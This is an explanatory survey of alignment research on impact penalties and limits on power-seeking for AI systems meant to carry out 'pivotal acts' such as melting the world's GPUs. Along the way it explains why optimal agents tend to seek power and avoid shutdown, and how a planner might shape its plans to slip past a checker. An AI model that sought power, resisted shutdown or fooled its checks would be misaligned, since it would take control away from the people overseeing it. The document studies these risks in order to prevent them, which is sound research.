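# Impact Penalties and Limits on Power-Seeking for AI Systems Built to Carry Out Pivotal Acts

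## Pivotal acts, limited AI systems and penalties on influence

An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score in proportion to how much the system changes the world or how much influence it gains. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, began to work on such penalties in the mid-2010s because nobody knew how to write down human values so that a very capable machine could safely maximise them. A general penalty on large effects looked easier to specify than a full account of the bad ones. An AI with such a penalty might be safe to use for one job even if its designers had left a lot out of its instructions.

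Some of these researchers expected several groups to become able to build dangerously capable AI at about the same time, and thought one careless group would be enough to cause a disaster. In their view, a careful group that got there first would quickly have to use its own AI to remove the danger.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment. In the Arbital article *Pivotal act*, he reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The counterpart is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same timescale.

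Most good deeds do not meet the billion-year standard. Yudkowsky's list of events that do not qualify includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis. He compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

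He calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. Someone whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still indirectly relevant. One of his examples is a heavily confined AI that can only report whether chosen theorems have proofs in standard set theory. It would help mathematics, which in turn helps alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many and would not change anyone's strategy.

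His main positive example is an AI that can design molecular machinery but cannot model human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher about 27 years of working time per calendar day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but a pivotal act need not solve it, as long as the act changes what determines whether it gets solved. This one counts because without the AI there would have been no uploaded researchers, and because they no longer have to race a world that thinks as fast as they do.

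"Pivotal" originally covered losses as well as wins, so a hostile AI's takeover was also a "pivotal event". Researchers kept finding that they had no clear way to talk about the wins alone, and by late 2021 they had narrowed the term to good events. It also reached a wider audience around then, after MIRI published a series of conversations on AI risk. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that people had since picked up the phrase from context and were applying it to anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI) by some years or decades. One commenter replies that a delay can qualify, but only alongside a second plan that uses the extra time to secure a lasting win.

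The same point arises over the best-known example, an AI that melts every GPU (the type of chip on which most AI runs) and then shuts itself down. In the discussion under *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, one reader calls this the canonical case. Another replies that people would build more GPUs, so the system would have to keep melting them until some better arrangement existed. This seems right, and it means the AI would have to do much more than act once. It would have to keep its influence for as long as it needed to keep melting GPUs, which could be years.

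### Task-directed AGI

Yudkowsky had in mind a task-directed AGI for such work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as a general AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope and achievable with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a genie and contrasted it with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. With a genie, people work out which short-term tasks lead to a good future, and the AI carries out those tasks.

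Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, uses the toy example of an AI told to paint all the cars pink. A safe system would stop once the cars were painted, while an unsafe one would keep going until it had filled the reachable universe with pink cars, because more effort always yields a little more of what it pursues.

Such a system could ask its operators questions before and during a task, and its developers could limit its powers to what the task needs. Describing a safe way to cure cancer, though hard, may also be simpler than describing everything that people value. By Arbital's own estimate, these advantages would only reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Because the system obeys orders, the people who give them will also be tempted to misuse it for as long as it runs.

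Yudkowsky tied this design to the pivotal act in *Minimality principle*, where he argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He measures a plan's danger by the kind of thinking it requires of the AI, rather than by how alarming its physical steps look. Finding a task that fits this principle is an open problem. A limited AI is easy to make safe if it need not achieve anything; Yudkowsky's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* poses the harder problem of naming a task that a limited AI could perform and that would make great progress towards a good long-run future.

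### States, rewards and optimal values

Most formal work on limiting impact uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. An agent is whatever chooses the actions. At each step it is in a state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward R. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1.

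Two quantities do most of the work. V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever the merits of a, and acts as well as possible afterwards. The textbook page *Value of an Optimal Policy*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, links them in two lines, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′:

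Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)], summed over all s′

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions a

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends making coffee in a kitchen and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In the kitchen, it can expect a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it starts in the hall outside instead, it has three actions to choose from.

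- If it enters the kitchen, it earns nothing on that step and 10 from the next, so Q\* is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is its best action, so V\* in the hall is 9.
- If it waits, it is still in the hall one step later, and Q\* is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.
- If it locks the kitchen for good, Q\* is 0.

All three actions earn an immediate reward of zero, but they differ in what they leave the robot able to do. Alignment researchers call this attainable utility, meaning how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current state, whether or not it tries. Locking the door lowers the robot's attainable utility by 8.1 units compared with waiting. The same calculation works for any other reward function, including ones the robot does not have. An agent with high attainable utility across a wide range of goals has power in the technical sense. Alex Turner's proposed penalty on power builds on differences in attainable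 utility between actions.

### Two ways to set a limit

Here u is how well a plan does the task and I is its measured impact. Impact is measured by comparing the outcome with a baseline, usually the outcome if the agent had done nothing. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) put the limit into the objective. Their agent maximises u − λI, where λ sets how much each unit of impact counts against a plan (they write the penalty as μR). The alternative is to cap impact at B, so the agent maximises u alone but may choose only among plans with I ≤ B.

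The two can give very different results. Suppose an AI is told to clear an invasive weed from a lake and has found three plans. The numbers below are invented.

| Plan | u | I | u − 0.03I | u − 0.02I | Allowed if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the weed by hand in one bay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | yes |
| Mow the whole lake bed | 0.6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | yes |
| Drain the lake | 1.0 | 21 | 0.37 | 0.58 | no |

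The agent pulls weed by hand at λ = 0.03, drains the lake at λ = 0.02, and mows under an impact budget of 10. No value of λ would make it mow, because hand-pulling scores higher than mowing whenever λ is above about 0.011, and draining scores higher than mowing whenever λ is below about 0.036. An operator who gradually lowered λ would therefore see harmless weeding down to 0.025, and at the next step the agent would drain the lake. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this sort of jump. The budget avoids it here but has a fault of its own. It doesn't penalize impact below the ceiling, so the agent mows even though mowing has nine more units of impact than hand-pulling and gains only 0.1 in u.

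A penalty also fails if u has no upper limit. If u counts every weed killed anywhere, a plan to sterilise all the lakes on a continent might add a million to u and only ten thousand to λI, so the agent would favour the plan despite the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore require a bounded u, with a score close to the maximum fairly easy to reach, and they leave the penalty unbounded. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has an impact of 0. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, so the agent will never choose a plan for which u − λI is negative. Since u is at most 1, every plan it chooses has I no greater than 1/λ, which is 50 when λ = 0.02. Bounding u thus limits measured impact, but it does not protect anyone from effects that the measure misses.

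### From side effects to influence

Yudkowsky's list of open problems for task-directed AGI followed Armstrong and Levinstein's paper in March 2016, and in the same year Taylor and colleagues (2016) put impact measures on MIRI's research agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea into mainstream machine learning. It aimed to stop ordinary robots from knocking over vases, and proposed penalising an agent's influence as well as its side effects. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues then penalised agents for making states of the world unreachable, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced reachable states with attainable utility. Turner extended this work to power in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Researchers have since applied the approach to language models.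 In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) subtract a weighted penalty when a group of overseers scores an agent's proposed action differently from a cautious default, and they adjust the weight, λ, as failures occur. The basic method has hardly changed. The survey of this literature in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes a penalty for departing from a baseline, which is often inaction.

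In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising an agent's influence, meaning what it is in a position to do, rather than what it does. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a full bucket of water into a room with delicate electronic equipment, whether or not it plans to mop there. They considered measuring influence by empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its future state. This is roughly a count, in bits, of how many different futures the agent can reliably choose between. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and giving it the key would increase it. They suggested penalising empowerment, which other researchers had used as a reward.

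They saw that penalizing empowerment would not work as it stood. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If a bystander is writing down everything the agent does, empowerment is at its maximum, though the impact may be trivial. The penalty could even lead an agent to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. Turner and colleagues added that the measure depends on how the actions are encoded. The proposal described well what to limit but gave no sound way to measure it.

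Even with better measures of impact, it would be unclear what it means to perform a pivotal act under a limit on effects, because a pivotal act is by definition a very large effect. Arbital's *Low impact* acknowledges that a low-impact AGI that carries out a pivotal act has, in a certain sense, "a very vast impact on many galaxies", because a hostile AI will now not consume them. If that effect counts in full, a strict limit forbids the act or favours a version of it that will probably fail. If everything that follows from completing the task is exempt, then so is pink paint made of machines that go on copying themselves after the last car is done. If only the good consequences are exempt, someone has to tell the AI which consequences are good, and the limit was supposed to make that unnecessary.

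## The case for a low-impact AI given one decisive task

A limit on side effects could be worth having even if people still have to tell the AI which results of a pivotal act they want. Most of the ways a powerful AI could turn a task into a disaster are not part of the task. Supporters of a general limit hope to rule these out together, without having to think of each one.

### Big effects and bad effects

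Yudkowsky often explains the idea with the Sorcerer's Apprentice scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a May 2016 talk at Stanford, he gives the broom a utility function u that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The goal concerns only one cauldron, but the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket always raises its expected score very slightly, and u has no penalty for flooding the workshop. Yudkowsky suggests that under human preferences a flood would subtract ten points and a death at least a thousand, and that many other outcomes would matter too.

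Designers could try to copy all of these entries into the broom's scoring function, or they could subtract a measure of impact, I, so that the broom scores 1 − I with a full cauldron and −I with an empty one. A flood changes the floor, the furniture and the books, which filling the cauldron doesn't require. The broom would therefore score higher by stopping once the cauldron is full, even without a specific penalty for floods.

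The case for penalizing impact rests on the hope, set out in Yudkowsky's list of open problems, that "big impact" may be a much simpler idea than "bad impact". What counts as bad depends on human values, which are too detailed to describe briefly. A definition of big impact might be simple enough that engineers could write it down, or an AI could learn it from a manageable number of examples, and it would still give the right answer in unfamiliar cases. An AI that avoided all big effects, or checked them with its users, would therefore avoid the bad ones.

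In his example of an AI told to "just paint all cars pink", the word "just" rules out many plans. Spelling it out would take one clause against painting everything in sight in case some of it is a car, another against building a second AI that paints the cars and then carries on, and another against paint machines that keep replicating. All of these plans involve an enormous amount of change that pink cars don't require, so one general limit on change would exclude them, along with similar plans nobody has thought of yet. This matters more as the AI becomes more capable. A list of prohibitions can cover only the abilities its writers have in mind. If the AI later learns to build molecular machinery, the list may have no entry for it, but a limit on total change would already apply.

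Such a limit wouldn't stop the AI from painting the cars white and relying on pink light because white paint is cheaper. It could also miss small harms. By most physical measures, an AI that shoots a person standing between it and a car changes less of the world than one that repaints a street. Yudkowsky lists the safety of bystanders as a separate requirement. This gap may be tolerable for a pivotal act, since the main fear is that the AI takes over the world, and it is hard to picture a takeover that changes very little.

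Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give further reasons to think that impact is easier to teach than value. People with opposing values can still agree about how large an impact is. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Rough proxies also work better for impact than for value. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would disturb many things they do care about, so the moon is useful to track. Finally, designers can safely make an AI overestimate its impact, because it will merely get less done. This last reason is weaker for a pivotal act, because an AI that gets too little done leaves the world exposed to the next AI.

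Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, doubted that impact needed separate treatment. In the comments under Yudkowsky's list, he proposed having people reject plans with huge side effects and letting the AI learn from the rejections. If big changes are often objectionable, a competent learner should pick that up on its own. In a related exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky replied that some parts of what people want are far easier to learn than others. A cautious, low-impact AI might make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making's long-run effects on society. Yudkowsky thought it over 50% likely that an AI acting on its own judgement of the good would be much harder to build than one that avoids needless effects and reports the large ones.

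Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how well designers need to understand what the AI has learned. Yudkowsky thought that a concept learned from labelled examples could look perfect in tests and fail once the AI had cleverer plans to choose from. If impact has a simple core, people could check that the AI had learned the right concept, but only if they can find that core. Naiff and Goel are closer to Christiano. They suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact, but warn that a model may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

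### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein made a detailed early attempt to define low impact. Their baseline is a world in which the AI is never turned on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. They also put the AI in a sealed box so that people outside cannot see whether it is running. The box only keeps the AI's mere existence from making a difference, so the penalty is still needed to restrain its actions.

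Every action moves some atoms, so a world in which the AI acts can never be identical to one in which it doesn't. Definitions of low impact differ in how they exclude changes that don't matter, and they can give different results even for a simple case, such as an AI that cures one patient's cancer and does nothing else.

One approach uses a huge number of coarse variables. Designers choose millions or billions of unrelated facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all of these facts match. If V_w is the full set of values in world w, impact is

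I = the largest value of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|, over all worlds w

The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure a billion quantities. The definitions don't need to be perfect either. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire. The variables matter as a group because an AI with a drastic plan would have to keep all of them steady at once. The cancer cure would incur almost no penalty, since one patient's survival has no predictable effect on Io or on share prices.

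The formula is flawed because it measures only the largest change in the probability of any one combination of values. Suppose there are 2,000 combinations. Without the AI, the world is equally likely to end up in any of the first thousand, and with the AI it is equally likely to end up in any of the other thousand. The AI has completely changed which outcomes are possible, but each probability has moved by only 0.001, so I is 0.001. With billions of variables, there would be vastly more combinations, and I could be far smaller. Adding up the absolute changes would give 2, the highest possible total.

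Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one option. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) suggest the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This distance would register the shift. No distance helps against an AI that already controls the world, since it could set the variables to any values. Armstrong and Levinstein concede this, and want the penalty to stop the AI before it gains that control.

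Another approach asks how much it matters to know whether the AI came on. If its impact is low, this knowledge should make little difference to anything people care about. Let U be a large set of utility functions that covers roughly all human concerns, and let F be a large set of other facts about the world. Then

I = the largest value of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|, over all u′ in U and all collections S of facts from F

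Here E is an expected value. An AI could rearrange the sand in a desert without penalty if no function in U depended on it. But with the cancer cure, if U includes the preferences of the patient's family, X makes a great difference to at least one function, and the penalty is large even though the operators wanted the cure.

Because the test compares expected values, it can also miss a gamble. If the AI's plan is equally likely to cause a great benefit or an equally great harm, the expected value doesn't change. To catch this, U would need another function, such as one that scores any upheaval as bad. The functions also need a common scale, because doubling all the values of one function doubles its effect on I.

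Armstrong and Levinstein's other main idea is that low impact means being hard to detect later. They imagine someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If nobody today could tell from all the evidence whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the corresponding measure is

I = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

where b is background information from before X, and g is an event at some later date, perhaps fifty years on. P stands for the judgement of an ideal reasoner with access to all the evidence at that date, and E′ is the AI's own estimate of how that judgement would come out. Fooling the neighbours would therefore not be enough.

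An ideal reasoner with all the evidence might always be able to tell, however. A second version therefore gives the reasoner a growing random sample of the evidence and measures ρ, the fraction needed to favour one answer by more than ten to one. If the AI had remade the world, a tiny sample would be enough. The cured patient might leave decades of medical records and perhaps some children, but the reasoner would probably have to see a lot of the world before finding them, so the cure would count as low impact. As printed, the paper's formula sets the penalty equal to ρ, which would reward the AI for being conspicuous. The penalty has to fall as ρ rises, for example as I = 1 − ρ.

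These measures all depend on the AI's own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI that can modify itself might change the part that makes the predictions, which would also change what "low impact" means. They reply that an AI committed to low impact would want its future versions to share the commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring.

### Asking operators about the largest effects

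An impact measure could be useful even if people made all the final decisions. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. Stripping the neighbours' houses for materials and leaving the family better off would both be large effects, but the AI should avoid only the first. They want the AI to notify people of large effects as well as avoid them. It could list the effects it expects a plan to have, from largest to smallest, and the operators could approve or forbid each one.

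If an impact measure is used to list a plan's largest effects for the operators to review, it doesn't have to separate good effects from bad ones. It only has to include every large effect, so that the operators don't miss one. For a plan to melt the world's GPUs, the list would start with the intended loss of computing power, which the operators already know about. A little further down, they might see that hospitals could no longer run their scanners, and ask for a different plan.

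The order of the list matters because people can make only so many checks. Yudkowsky pictured a team of ten, each able to make four careful checks and forty quick ones a day. Together they could make 440 checks, so they would miss a catastrophe in thousandth place.

The AI might also look for plans that pass the check. Yudkowsky's later list of design principles, written as part of a work of fiction and reposted by another user as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, addresses this by separating planning from checking. One component looks for a plan with good results over, say, a day. Another then checks whether the plan has effects over the next year and outputs yes or no. The planner never receives this output, so it cannot use it to disguise its plans better. The checker can safely be somewhat more capable than the planner because it only raises warnings.

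### Plans that people can abort

A low-impact AI should also be easy to interrupt, but switching it off may not be enough. If it has already released replicating machines to paint a car, they will go on painting without it. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky therefore asks for plans that people can call off at any stage with little lasting effect. The AI would build a quiet self-destruct mechanism into every machine, including any copies the machines make of themselves. If the impact budget is B, carrying out the plan until any time t and then aborting it must have a total impact of at most B.

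This is a strict condition for a pivotal act, because once the AI has melted half the world's GPUs, no abort command will restore them. The 2022 list has a weaker version, which only requires low impact from the moment the switch is pressed. An AI that melts GPUs could meet this version, and operators who saw something going wrong could still save the other half.

Even the simpler problem of describing a safe shutdown has no agreed solution. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* points out that an AI that cares only about staying off might build a subagent to seize all available matter and prevent anyone from ever turning the AI back on. Making the AI indifferent between all outcomes doesn't work either, because it then has no reason to choose a harmless one. An abort function would be harder to describe, since it must also deal with everything the AI has already started.

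### Yudkowsky's own assessment

Yudkowsky did not think that anyone had a working definition of low impact. According to MIRI's transcript of his Stanford talk, he concluded, "We can't figure out how to say 'low impact.'" He first considers a measure that counts how many things in the AI's model of the world an action disturbs. This works while the model is small. Then the AI learns about gravity, and in its updated model, moving a hand also accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every action now disturbs everything, so every action has the same penalty, and the AI behaves as if it had none. This is dangerous because the measure would pass its early tests and fail only when the AI became smarter.

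Measuring how far things move, rather than how many move, avoids that problem but leaves others. The AI might cancel out the benefits of its task, prevent the world from changing, or exploit chaotic systems such as the weather, where everything would move anyway.

Six years later, Yudkowsky still included low impact in his list of principles, but warned that it is much easier to name than to define mathematically. The designers have to define impact before they know how the AI will represent the world. He also wants the penalty to be bounded, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein leave theirs unbounded. Without a bound, far-fetched possibilities can dominate the expected impact. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of an impact of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to it. But a bound can also make the penalty too weak. If u and the penalty are both capped at 1, a one-in-ten chance of destroying everything adds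 only 0.1 to the expected penalty, and an AI could accept that risk for a large enough gain in u. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on the penalty alone. Under his other principles, the AI should also settle for adequate plans and avoid strange ones.

Nayebi's more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also gives low impact a supporting role. It combines five objectives in strict order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. For low impact, it uses an extension of attainable utility preservation, which looks at changes in what the agent can achieve.

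## The case for penalising gains in the agent's own power

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), thinks earlier impact measures were wrong to focus on physical change. Physical change is a poor guide to harm, because almost every action disturbs something and some enormous disturbances matter to nobody. The main danger from a very capable AI is that it will take control away from people. To do that, it would have to become much more powerful, whatever it wanted the control for. Turner therefore proposes to penalise the AI for gaining power and otherwise let it do its task.

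### Catastrophe as a loss of control

Suppose a settler has found good farmland, and a stranger seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. Very little has changed physically, but the stranger can now farm there instead of the settler. The settler's attainable utility has fallen for a wide range of goals, while the stranger's has risen. An asteroid strike would lower attainable utility for nearly everyone, even a trout that only wants to survive. Turner calls this an objective catastrophe, an event that destroys many different agents' ability to get what they want.

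Other events are catastrophes only for agents with very odd goals. For example, an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoelace can no longer get anything it values. Turner thinks human goals are seldom so fragile. People can usually make up for losses as long as they have energy, time and control over their future. The worst catastrophes are therefore those that take this control away.

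Turner combines this with an older idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. His resulting catastrophic convergence conjecture says that unaligned goals tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophe because such goals create incentives to seek power. A goal is unaligned here if pursuing it optimally would not do what people want. The conjecture rests on the claims that people's long-run prospects stay reasonably good while they keep control of the future, and that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control only if it wants the power for its own goal.

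There are exceptions. An agent rewarded for doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An agent that valued human suffering for its own sake would cause a catastrophe even if power were no use to it. An AI could also mismanage an electricity grid and set off a nuclear war by accident. Turner sets these cases aside, along with the combined effects of many AI systems, and considers a single capable AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said he thinks that if an AI ranks all the outcomes it could bring about and picks the best, very few objectives would lead it to pick a non-catastrophic one.

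### "Do the task, but don't gain power"

If unaligned goals are dangerous because they lead to power-seeking, designers could accept an imperfect goal and remove the incentive to seek power. Turner tells the AI to make paperclips, or paint the car pink, but not to gain power. The agent still maximises u − λI, but I is now how much more power a plan gives it than doing nothing would. Turner distinguishes this conceptual version of AUP from the formulas meant to implement it, which have loopholes of their own.

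An AI that makes paperclips could build dozens of factories or get a little more out of the machines it already has. Suppose building factories gives u = 0.9 and I = 6, while improving the use of existing machines gives u = 0.5 and I = 1. With λ = 0.1, building factories scores 0.3 and improving the use of existing machines scores 0.4. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI still does some work.

Because this is a trade-off, some gains in power remain acceptable. For example, an AI that has to invent a better solar cell will become more capable in general if it reads a textbook on materials science. Turner thinks the AI would prefer plans that don't gain unnecessary power, so it might read the textbook but would not copy itself onto thousands of computers. This depends on someone finding a value of λ that permits useful plans but not dangerous ones. Turner assumes such a value exists for most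 realistic tasks.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a different reason for monitoring an agent's abilities. Designers often specify a reward badly and correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already done something irreversible. For example, a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment can no longer do the intended job well. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of other goals, even randomly generated ones, will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. For this purpose the penalty must cover losses of ability, whereas preventing takeover requires it to cover gains. Turner's early versions of AUP penalised both.

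### Why the agent looks inward

Turner's measure handles Yudkowsky's example of the moon, which defeats a measure that counts disturbed objects. The moon's tiny acceleration doesn't make the AI better or worse at anything, so it adds nothing to a penalty on power. The AI can calculate its attainable utilities from reward functions and its own predictions, so nobody has to decide which objects its model of the world should contain or identify the humans in it.

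Distance stops being a problem for the same reason. If an AI rearranged a group of stars that nobody could ever reach, the physical change would be vast, but the AI's abilities would stay the same. A measure of power excludes distant events that don't affect what the AI can do, so unlike a measure of physical change, it doesn't need a rule for discounting them.

Turner treats butterfly effects in much the same way. Suppose an agent in a maze can go north, which somehow causes a tornado in the east, or south, which makes a volcano erupt in the west. A measure of physical change would have to work out which disasters the agent is responsible for. But if the agent can't foresee either disaster, its expected ability to achieve its goals is the same whichever way it goes, so neither route is penalised. If it could foresee the tornado and exploit it, the tornado would count towards the penalty.

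Everything then depends on how well the AI can judge its own abilities, and on what exactly "power" means.

### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. They draw reward functions R from some probability distribution, work out how well an optimal agent would do on each from state s, and take the average:

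Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for being in s, and power should reflect only what the agent can still influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into something like an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a cell it can never leave. The right path leads to a hall with three doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. Every place has a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

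In the cell, the agent gets whatever reward the cell has. This averages 1/2, so the cell's power is 1/2. In the hall, the agent can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of three uniform draws averages 3/4, so the hall's power is 3/4.

The probability that going right is optimal is a different quantity from the hall's power. If γ is close to 1, the agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. It can end up in four places, each equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. The hall's power is also 3/4, but the two can differ. With two cells on the left instead of one, the hall's power would still be 3/4, but going right would be optimal for only 3/5 of reward functions. In the original layout with γ close to 0, the agent would compare only the rewards of the left cell and the hall itself, so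 each side would be optimal for half of reward functions.

Gaining power can be a detour for most reward functions. Suppose one road leads to a hill town, where the agent can settle or drive on to a junction that leads to two other towns. Another road leads straight to the junction. For a patient agent, the hill town has a power of 3/4, because it can reach all three towns from there, and the junction has a power of 2/3, because it can reach only two. But only a third of reward functions rank the hill town highest and so favour driving there. The rest favour going straight to the junction. Turner and colleagues use an example with these numbers to show that "optimal policies seek power" is not true by definition.

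The definition also assumes that the agent knows how to act optimally. They point out that some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. In one example there are five possible end states, two of which can be reached only through a pair of actions among an astronomical number of others. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2 by this measure. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, its power is 3/4, and if it could find all five it would be 5/6.

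This agent gained power by learning, without moving anywhere. A penalty based on the idealised definition would not count such gains, because that definition assumes the agent already acts optimally. A penalty based on the agent's real abilities would penalise it for reading the materials science textbook. The second penalty seems much safer for an AI that might learn to do something dangerous, but it also penalises the agent for gaining ordinary competence.

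### What the theorems prove

The figure of 3/4 depended on independent, uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues remove that assumption by counting rearrangements. Four different numbers can be assigned to the cell and the three rooms in 24 ways. Whatever the numbers are, six of these ways put the highest number in the cell, and the other 18 put it in one of the rooms.

Their theorems generalise this. Suppose the options on one side of a fork include a relabelled copy of all the options on the other side. Then, under some further conditions on the environment, most reward functions favour the side with more options, and that side usually also has more power. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger side as favour the smaller. The results that hold for every value of γ need symmetries that few environments have. Others apply more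 widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run.

Designers usually represent shutdown as a state the agent never leaves. If many other lasting states are available, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's normal score. The same reasoning implies that a robot will probably not stand forever on any particular spot in a room, but it can still cross that spot and move on, which it can't do with shutdown.

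Turner and colleagues note that their theorems require an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully, and an agent that acts optimally. Counting all rearrangements equally also ignores that designers try to choose good reward functions. And the theorems don't show when an agent that seeks power will take it away from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

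Real AI systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, which can apply to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever a setting leads it to choose an outcome in A, rearranging that setting would make it choose one in B. If n different rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A (at the fork, n is 3).

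Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. A better algorithm might find a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more, swapping the values of the key and the sword will send it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an AI for many tasks. They argue that these methods would eventually produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world.

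The theorem is about where decision procedures end up, and a procedure can end up with more options without seeking them. For example, a procedure that ignores its setting and picks a final outcome at random counts as retargetable, and it usually ends up in the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results are no cause for concern if the AI is aligned, isn't retargetable, or is retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes. They also warn that a trained agent may not be pursuing its reward function, since training uses rewards to adjust an agent and doesn't guarantee that the agent will aim for them.

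### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of this supports a prediction of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals (Goal Realization), that a wide range of agents would pursue power (Goal Pursuit), and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

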